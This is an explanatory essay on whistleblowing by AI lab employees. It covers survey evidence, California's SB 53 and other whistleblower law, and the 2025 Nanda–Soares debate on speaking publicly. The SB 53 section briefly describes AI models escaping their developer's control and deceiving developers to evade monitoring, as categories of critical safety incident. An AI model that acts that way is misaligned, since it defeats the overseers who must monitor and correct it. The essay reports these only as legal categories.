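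AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the losses through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, though, and the companies were judging their own systems.

These results probably apply to some AI concerns better than others. A manager who learns that a model's monitoring system has stopped working has good reason to repair it, just as she would have good reason to stop an embezzler. Slowing down the whole company because an employee thinks it is risking everyone's lives would be a sacrifice, and the two million ordinary reports don't show that managers are willing to make one.

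### What AI company staff know about reporting

AIWI surveyed staff at frontier AI companies, and its founder, Karl Koch, discussed early results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Of those whose company claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% didn't know it existed. Most had received no training, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

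Koch gave no sample size, and it makes a great difference. If 20 people answered, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 33% to 77%. If 200 answered, the range would be roughly 48% to 62%:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The respondents weren't a random sample either. AIWI sent links through its own network and later made a public appeal, and the survey was still open when Koch spoke. The 55% figure could be too low, because people in a whistleblowing charity's network might know more about policies than their colleagues, or too high, because staff who had looked for a policy without finding one may have been especially keen to answer.

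The figures are also getting old. At the time, OpenAI was the only company of the group that had published its policy. Transformer later reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own. A newer AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, could be more informative if its report includes the number of responses from each lab.

There is some outside evidence that training is poor. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored all eight companies it rated at zero for whistleblowing training. A zero may only mean that a company hadn't published evidence of training. But one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took a course on internal whistleblowing, which would give employees a good reason to avoid it.

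Staff who doubt their own judgement need someone to ask. Koch said one senior safety employee rated this doubt as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. AIWI runs a service that lets employees ask independent experts a question anonymously and without revealing anything confidential. If the answer is reassuring, they avoid raising a false alarm.

### Keeping quiet to protect a job or shares

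Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% is not the share of lab staff hiding a danger. It would include someone who thought a sales demonstration was misleading and said nothing. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do, which is also misrepresentation, though not the kind that worries people who fear extinction.

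Interviews suggest other reasons for silence. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a study of engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to do anything about them. Such an engineer may keep quiet because she thinks speaking up is pointless, even if nobody has threatened her. In at least 40% of the 30 notable cases, the whistleblower also doubted that anyone would act.

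Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed could lose large future payouts. It adds that the company's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. Such retaliation would be hard to prove, and fear of it could deter people from reporting even if it never happened.

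Self-censorship could also undermine independent reviews of whether a lab follows its own safety rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) list it among the obstacles to such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. But they also cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers things they haven't told senior management.

None of this measures how much owning shares keeps employees quiet. A better test would follow the same employees before and after they were free to sell. If they suddenly became more critical once they could sell, that would be strong evidence that the money had been keeping them quiet. If they didn't, loyalty, confidentiality or honest agreement with the company would be better explanations for their silence.

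### From proven fraud to a forecast

The fraud research applies best to an employee who can prove that her company knowingly published a false account of the risk. Like an accountant with a forged invoice, she would have documents an investigator could check.

An employee who has only a forecast can't offer that kind of proof, and there may be nothing to punish even if everyone believes her. *Call on AI companies*, a post announcing AIWI's campaign for open whistleblowing policies, notes that many of the risks in question don't involve breaking the law.

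An employee who warns others about AI risks may never find out whether the warning worked. If everyone is still alive in ten years, she can't tell whether it helped, whether it was unnecessary, or whether she was wrong about the danger.

So De George's demand for strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm is hard to meet for a fraud and even harder for a forecast. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio understates how often tips help, because awards can take years and a useful tip may not earn one, but it does show that the success stories are far from typical.

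It makes more sense to judge a warning by whether it leads to a smaller, observable result, such as a corrected statement or a regulator's request for test data. AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* reports that all six of its named whistleblowers brought about some change at their companies, but only two directly influenced new legislation. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, so six out of six isn't a success rate. The cases do suggest that an employee who asks for something her company can do by itself has a better chance than one who needs a new law.

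The studies may also overstate the harm to people who disclose a belief, because most of the people studied had accused someone of wrongdoing. Several lab employees have publicly given alarming estimates and kept their jobs. Disclosing facts is more like the cases studied. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an allegation they dispute, according to Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

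The choice of comparison can decide whether the cost is bearable. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million if her company retaliated. If she assumes the 60% rate found among notable whistleblowers, her expected loss is $1.2 million. If she thinks a signed statement of her views carries a 3% risk, it is $60,000:

0.60 × 2,000,000 = 1,200,000

0.03 × 2,000,000 = 60,000

Neither rate comes from a study of people in her position, and an average doesn't show how ruinous the outcome can be for one person. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still out of work when AIWI told his story. A researcher with savings and offers from other companies could survive losing $2 million in shares more easily than someone like Krupski could survive losing an ordinary salary. Whether she could bear the loss depends on how she and her family would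 live afterwards, which she can estimate much better than her chance of changing the world.

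## What the law requires, protects and forbids

American law almost never requires an AI lab employee to warn the public about her company's AI. It gives her some protection if she reports a concern to a manager or a government official, especially about lawbreaking, but very little if she goes to a newspaper. Most people who build frontier models work in California, so that state's law matters most.

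### Duties to warn

Most American states do not require a strong swimmer to help a drowning stranger. Vermont is one of the few exceptions, and its maximum fine is $100. Courts recognise a duty to act mainly when someone created the danger, or has a special relationship with the victim or with the person who threatens the victim. The Tarasoff ruling on therapists, for example, rested on the therapist's relationship with the patient.

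California's Supreme Court limited the duty to warn in 1980. A teenager in custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. Alameda County sent him home without telling the neighbours, and within a day he killed a boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because the teenager had not threatened an identifiable child, and it doubted that a general warning would have helped much. A lab researcher who fears that AI will harm everyone on Earth also has no identifiable victim to warn.

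An engineer at an AI lab might look more like someone who created the danger than like a bystander. Employees can be personally liable for harm they carelessly cause at work, but a court would have to find that someone was injured and that one engineer's silence helped cause the injury. No court appears to have required an AI researcher to warn the public on this ground.

Section 387 of California's Penal Code can punish managers for keeping quiet when they know a product has a serious danger that its users can't readily see. They must inform the state's workplace-safety agency and warn affected employees in writing within 15 days, or immediately if someone is at imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager in charge of safety testing could fall under this law. But it applies only to dangers that a government agency already regulates and that carry a substantial probability of death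 or serious injury. It probably doesn't cover forecasts about future models, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts the duty to report on the company. According to the text in AGORA, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

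An employee is more likely to have a legal duty to answer questions than to volunteer information. A court or legislature can subpoena her, as the New York City Council did with Daniel Kokotajlo, and a confidentiality agreement is not normally a valid reason to refuse. She also commits a crime if she knowingly lies to a federal investigator about something important.

#### What companies owe investors

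A company that sells shares to the public must describe the important risks in its prospectus. If the prospectus is misleading, investors can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed it and the banks that underwrote the sale. They can't normally sue a researcher just for knowing that it was misleading.

The press officer who wrote "remote" in the spokesman's notes faces more legal risk. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that a person can be liable for knowingly passing on someone else's false statement to investors with intent to defraud them.

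Securities law also restricts what an employee does with her own shares. If she learns that a prospectus leaves out a disastrous test result, she may not sell while investors don't know about it, but she has no duty to tell them.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff. The section covers reports to a government agency and reports inside the company to someone with the authority to deal with them.

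The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, but she doesn't have to be right. It also doesn't matter if her manager already knows. The California Supreme Court settled this in 2023, in the case of a nightclub worker who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The ruling helps at a lab, where her manager may have approved what she is reporting.

However, section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though tests show that, with a little manipulation, it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, the section doesn't protect a tester who warns the government.

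Lawmakers have closed this gap elsewhere by basing protection on how serious the danger is, so an employee doesn't have to identify a statute her employer has broken. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points to a federal law that protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

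California's judges have narrowed the gap a little. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by an inspector who said he had lost his job for objecting that his company was shipping defective aircraft parts. The court reasoned that federal aviation rules expressed a clear public policy in favour of safe aircraft. A researcher would need to find a similar policy on AI and could now cite SB 53, but that argument is untested.

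### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, the first state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was still in force that November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advised California on how to implement it. The law protects reports of some dangers even if the company has broken no law, but only when certain employees make them to the right people.

#### Who counts as a covered employee

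The whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An alignment researcher who tests models for deception probably qualifies. A press officer almost certainly doesn't, and a pre-training engineer probably doesn't either, even though she may be among the first to notice a new model behaving strangely.

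The word "responsible" could cause disputes because it might cover everyone on a safety team or only the people with authority over the team's decisions. A researcher may not learn which meaning applies until she is in court.

An earlier draft would also have protected contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrow definition is hard to justify on safety grounds. The law only lets people report to officials and managers, not publicize secrets a company may want to protect, so there is little reason to deny an engineer that right because of her job description.

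#### Which dangers qualify

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety.

The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also reach the threshold mentioned earlier (more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage) through a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

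- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage.

Human extinction meets the threshold for deaths, and a model that escapes control is one of the three listed causes. It is less clear whether a 10% estimate describes a "specific" danger. The researcher could point out that the definition covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing one. The company's lawyers could reply that her estimate depends on models nobody has built and on how governments will respond to them. She would have a much stronger case if she could name a model, a test it had failed and a release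 date.

Other serious dangers don't qualify. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the draft would not cover a model that helped terrorists make conventional explosives, and the final law doesn't list that danger either. The law also seems to exclude a gradual loss of human control through thousands of separate decisions, because no single incident would cause the harm.

The incident-reporting rules have a similar limit. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. If the deception happens in ordinary use and materially increases catastrophic risk, and the company misses the 15-day reporting deadline, an employee can report a violation of the law without having to prove that her forecast is specific.

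#### Whom she can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include journalists, the public or the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports to that office. If she reports a violation of the law there, section 1102.5 should still protect her.

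Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in a report.

The Attorney General can pass a report to legislators or other agencies but must first consider trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymized annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. An employee who believes the public deserves the truth is therefore best protected if she reports to officials, even though they may never publish what she tells them.

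#### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

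Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues over her dismissal must show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask the judge for an order restraining the company while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

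### Reporting a misleading statement

SB 53 bars developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own frontier models or about how they manage that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

The ban could be hard to enforce against a claim like the spokesman's that the risk is "remote". If he was talking about AI in general over the next ten years, the company could argue that he wasn't describing risk from its own frontier models. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a remark about a model that doesn't exist yet might fall outside the ban. The claim would be easier to challenge if he had said the company's newest model posed only a remote risk.

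He could also say that "remote" was his opinion. In a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-sale document can be misleading if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it, or if he leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A California court could reason the same way about AI risk. Internal messages in which executives put the risk at 10% would then be strong evidence, if they concerned the same risk as the public statement.

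A covered employee can report such a statement to the Attorney General or a federal authority under SB 53. Other employees can do so under section 1102.5, because a breach of SB 53 is a violation of state law and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report one. So even the press officer is protected if she tells the Attorney General that her employer made her write something misleading. She keeps that protection even if the Attorney General later decides that the statement was honest and reasonable, as long as she had reasonable cause to think it wasn't.

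The company itself has little to fear from the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is one two-millionth of its value:

1,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000005

Bad publicity and questions from investors would probably worry executives more. If the misleading statement appears in a prospectus, an employee can also report it to the SEC. Federal law protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC. Once a company has sold shares to the public, the law also protects employees who report shareholder fraud to Congress or a supervisor.

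### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write detailed rules.

Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the version agreed at the end of 2025 left out these protections, but AI Law Wiki lists them among the provisions of the March amendment. The difference matters less because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They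 can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to notify the employer first.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The state's general whistleblower statute already covers dangers that don't involve breaking the law. An engineer who worries about a lawful but dangerous release may therefore have better protection in Illinois or New York than in California, where she is more likely to work.

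In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission said this protection would extend to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The tool lets people report breaches to the Commission confidentially. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the Commission should tell them what it has done. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* adds that they can answer follow-up questions anonymously.

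The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes changes to the deadlines for high-risk systems. The Commission had announced the August date before those amendments, so an employee should check that it still applies before relying on it.

Unlike California's law, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They are protected if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may also go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are likely to do nothing. In either case, they must be disclosing a suspected breach of EU law, and a high estimate of extinction risk is not in itself a breach.

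Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where EU law no longer applies. British legislation protects employees who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be in danger. A British employment tribunal has interpreted "likely" in the same legislation to mean more probable than not. On that reading, a 10% chance of extinction might not qualify, although a researcher could argue that such a chance already puts people in danger.

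Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

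The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whether or not they work on safety. It would protect workers who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let foreigners steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) says these reports could go to Congress, the Justice Department or the worker's own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

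Journalists aren't on that list either. The bill also may not cover the more speculative dangers. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a public-health test might cover some catastrophes but would less clearly cover risks such as AI persuasion.

### Contracts and trade secrets

An employee with a good legal case may still be afraid to pursue it because of a contract she signed. American courts usually enforce agreements between competent adults. They can refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower if enforcement would harm the public, but she can't know in advance what a judge will decide.

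Agreements not to criticise a company can last for life and cover opinions based entirely on public facts, as OpenAI's did until 2024. Companies enforce such restrictions. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical memoir, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer reports that at a London event she mimed sealing her lips and let her fellow speaker answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

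Several laws limit these contracts:

- SB 53 bars developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.
- Since 2022, California has required many exit agreements to leave departing staff free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Whether a misleading television interview counts as an act "in the workplace" is unclear.
- An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

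The SEC rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. Lawyers for OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on the same rule in their complaint about the company's agreements. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it doesn't help someone who wants to give an interview.

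#### When a secret is a trade secret

A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because it is secret. Model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, are an obvious example. It is less clear whether the result of a failed safety test qualifies. A company could argue that competitors would save money by learning which safeguards don't work, whereas an employee could argue that hiding the result only spares the company embarrassment.

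The difference matters because someone who wrongly discloses a trade secret can be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so there is good reason to see a lawyer before doing anything else with a document.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the Attorney General about a grave danger, even one that breaks no law, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation. If her employer sued her over a protected report, the lawsuit might well count as retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. Until a court decides that, she would be safer if she could also identify a law that the company may have broken.

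### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, three months after insiders complained that its agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Transformer found that the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees to people who use it. In December 2025, Transformer also reported that Anthropic would soon publish its own policy, apparently without a scandal or regulator forcing the company to do so.

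Karl Koch of AIWI wants companies to publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Without such figures, staff can't tell whether the system ever changes a decision. OpenAI hadn't agreed to publish them by then. Koch said that another AI company, which he declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

A company policy can go further than the law, for example by protecting engineers who aren't covered employees. But it protects them much less if the company can rewrite it or if they can't enforce it in court. Before relying on a policy, an employee should check whether it forbids retaliation for reporting dangers that don't involve breaking the law, who investigates complaints against the chief executive, and whether she can go to a regulator without asking the company first.

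### Four acts under California law

Suppose the researcher says publicly that she puts the risk at 10%. No general law forbids this, but neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects it. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a good reason.

California law may also protect her. The state forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and in 1979 its Supreme Court read that phrase to include supporting a cause. An employee who signs a letter asking for an AI law has a plausible claim to protection. Her claim is weaker if she only posts a percentage estimate of the risk, or if her post mostly attacks her employer's products.

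Telling her husband what she believes is also legal. But confidentiality agreements don't usually make an exception for spouses, so she would probably breach hers by describing an unreleased model to him. California's marital privilege would generally let the couple keep that conversation out of court, but it wouldn't make the breach lawful. If he used important secret information about the company to trade its shares, he could be liable for insider trading. She could be liable too if she had told him so that he could profit.

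| Act | Is it legal? | Does the law protect her job? | Where the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a risk estimate in public | Yes, if she reveals no confidential facts and no valid agreement forbids it | Usually not | Whether her statement counts as political activity |
| Reporting a misleading statement to a regulator | Yes, and she can include trade secrets if she reports a suspected violation in confidence | Yes, under section 1102.5; covered employees can also use SB 53 if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority | Whether she had reasonable cause to think the statement broke the law, especially if it concerned future models |
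| Giving confidential test results to a journalist | Probably a breach of contract, and possibly unlawful disclosure of a trade secret | Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects it | Whether the results are a trade secret, and whether a judge would enforce the agreement despite a grave public danger |
| Telling a spouse | Yes for her beliefs; probably a breach of contract for confidential facts | No specific protection, though her employer is unlikely to find out | Whether a court would award the company anything if her husband told nobody and made no trades |

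## Speaking inside the company or in public

Many worried lab employees keep their views inside the company because they think they can do more good there. In September 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon resigned, researchers, including several who worked at the labs, argued on the forum LessWrong about whether this is a good reason for not speaking publicly.

### The 2025 debate

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau started the argument with a post about people who had joined a lab to make AI safer. They wrote that many of these people thought the race between labs was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and would prefer a ban on AGI. Bagiński and Buteau urged them to say so publicly and to explain that, in a saner world, people would agree not to build such systems until someone knew how to do it safely.

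Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies why models do what they do, disagreed. He thought a ban had no realistic chance of passing and that governments would probably implement it badly. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one with better odds. He also thought a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab and reduce his influence there. He wrote that readers were free to be suspicious of him, but that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

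Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just co-written a book arguing for a global ban, answered that policymakers couldn't tell whether the danger was real, partly because lab staff so rarely said the world would be better off without the race. He accepted that hiding one's views to keep influence wasn't necessarily wrong, but called it "really sketchy". If officials look to the labs for a warning and everyone there stays quiet to protect their influence, the officials do nothing, and their inaction seems to prove that warnings are useless.

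Soares was also worried about technical interviews. He thought most listeners to alignment podcasts heard cheerful optimism and none of the horror that a greater than 5% chance of destroying humanity should cause. A researcher could correct this by saying in a friendly aside that the whole situation was crazy and that stopping would be better, then returning to her research.

Nanda partly conceded the point, admitting that viewers of his recent interview might draw some wrong conclusions if they thought he was speaking his mind fully. But companies decide who may give interviews and often want to edit them, and a researcher who caused trouble would lose permission. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

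That assumption doesn't help listeners much, because they can't tell how much he is holding back. A speaker who sounds mildly concerned might privately put the risk at 1% or at 50%. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, though, Nanda said that if the early stages went well, people could be fairly confident that a system wasn't sabotaging them, and perhaps even more confident in the next one, then added, "Or maybe not. I don't know". Listeners heard that he was unsure about the methods, which is useful even without a number.

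Despite their argument, both men saw value in speaking up inside the company. Nanda recommended writing an internal memo and sharing alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels. Soares replied that, for a little-known researcher, honest and courageous attempts to change the company's culture from inside were probably even better than public statements. They disagreed about what to do if a company punished the friendly aside. Soares thought the researcher should challenge the company and perhaps leave, because it would be using her work to reassure people while stopping her from describing the danger. Nanda attributed such a punishment to ordinary caution by press staff, who have little to do with the people deciding how to train models.

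### What influence has to be worth

The influence argument is hard to check because private persuasion leaves few traces. Nanda feared that senior figures would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, and said this had probably happened to some extent already. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind replied that he had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. Looking back, he could rarely name anything concrete he should have feared. A researcher who worked on capabilities at Anthropic said he regularly told colleagues that the world's approach to AI was reckless and faced few social consequences for it, though he didn't expect the same at other labs.

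An employee who stays silent to protect her influence should compare how much she would have if she spoke with how much she would have if she didn't. Suppose she has a 5% chance of persuading an executive to delay a dangerous launch, and a public statement would cut that to 4%. By speaking, she would lose one percentage point, not all five. If she can't name a decision she hopes to change or a person she hopes to persuade, she may not have much influence to protect.

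Public dissent can also give people inside a company more influence. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff deciding that they work for the bad guys, because the companies would then struggle to keep and hire talented people. After Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked and critics attacked it, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section overriding state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes leave the main problem in place, since states still couldn't halt a model themselves. But insiders had little chance to change the bill privately earlier, because Anthropic had circulated it in a way that made it hard for them to object.

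### Stating a risk without asking for a ban

In 2026, Nanda estimated on frominside.ai that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, The Jerusalem Post reported. This doesn't contradict his position in 2025, when he declined to campaign for a ban but didn't say the danger was small. According to SMARTmania, he said he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, which is close to what he told Soares.

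Other people in the 2025 debate also held combinations of estimates and policy views that an outsider might not guess. One OpenAI employee thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny and opposed any pause on AI, but would happily support a ban on dangerous superintelligence before anyone built it. The Anthropic capabilities researcher was about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the current course, but he kept making models more capable because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence.

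An employee can tell the public how dangerous she thinks AI is without joining a campaign, and staying out of one may make things easier for her at work. Nanda's objections to advocating a ban are mostly about whether it could pass and whether it would work, so they don't show that a researcher should keep her estimate of the risk to herself.

### How silence can sustain itself

Even people who want to speak may be waiting for one another. Suppose ten employees of a lab all think the danger is grave, and each will say so publicly once enough colleagues have. One will speak even if nobody else has, so her threshold is 0. Another needs one colleague to go first, another needs two, and so on up to a threshold of 9.

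The employee with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to speak. Once those two have spoken, the employee with threshold 2 does too, and so on until all ten have spoken.

Suppose the employee with threshold 0 had left for a university job a month earlier. Each of the other nine needs at least one colleague to speak first, so nobody speaks. A reporter would find no alarmed employees instead of ten, although the beliefs of the remaining nine are exactly the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while an almost identical crowd goes home.

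If the employee who left had a threshold of 5, meaning they would have spoken once five colleagues had, then five people speak and the rest stay silent, because the next employee needs six others to speak first.

#### Letters and conditional pledges

A joint letter can help because organisers can collect names privately and publish them together. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July 2026 letter that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, Gold reported. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Without common knowledge, many colleagues can share a worry while each thinks they are unusual for having it.

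*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more demanding step, a pledge by researchers to stop their capabilities work, but only if enough others make the same pledge. Even before the pledge took effect, governments might learn more from it than from an open letter, because signatories would be committing to something that could hurt them personally.

Researchers could use a similar pledge just for speaking. Suppose ten people would each speak if at least five others did, so nobody goes first. If the organisers promise to publish the names only once six people have signed, all ten can safely sign.

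That wouldn't help the nine employees in the earlier example, because some groups need one person who is willing to go first. The employee with threshold 9 needs nine others, but there are only eight. Without her, the employee with threshold 8 has only seven others, so he drops out too, and so does each remaining employee in turn.

#### September 2026

Coxon posted on a Tuesday, Evan Hubinger backed him the same day, and employees of OpenAI and DeepMind had joined in by Friday. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, called it "a bit of a dam break", according to The Irish Times. Coxon had invited this at the end of his thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, where he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

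The ten employees seem to have prompted this, but other explanations fit too. Hubinger probably didn't need anyone to go first. In the 2025 debate, Soares had already pointed to an Anthropic researcher called Evan, evidently Hubinger, as someone who could say such things and keep his job. More than 1,300 lab employees had also signed the July letter, so nobody who spoke in September was the first to express concern. And the Hugging Face hack had given everyone a new reason to worry at about the same time, so people may have spoken up independently.

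Every speaker also counts equally in the model, which is unrealistic. Fortune (2026) reported that the July signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A junior engineer probably feels safer speaking alongside her chief executive than alongside fifty strangers. The best evidence would come from asking the people who spoke in September whether they had wanted to speak earlier, and what they had been waiting for.

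The July letter did not settle the argument between Nanda and Soares either. Nanda had said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to stop. Far more than 50 signed in July, but they asked only for the tools needed to slow down.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to make collective action last. It began as a small unofficial project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's post. She said some lab workers might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

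Besides persuading privately or resigning, employees can form a coalition and speak up together. A company will find it harder to ignore two hundred engineers asking why it skipped a promised test than to ignore one, especially if it can't easily replace them. The coalition's leverage will depend on how many current employees join and whether they can agree on particular commitments to enforce, which is harder than agreeing that they are worried.

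### When people feel they must sound alarmed

A norm of speaking up can also push people to exaggerate. If colleagues treat silence as cowardice, an employee who thinks the risk is 1% may sign a statement written by people who think it is 30%. She might also say 5% because 1% sounds complacent. Each inflated estimate makes the next one seem more reasonable. Nanda's warning against mistaking disagreement for corruption applies here too.

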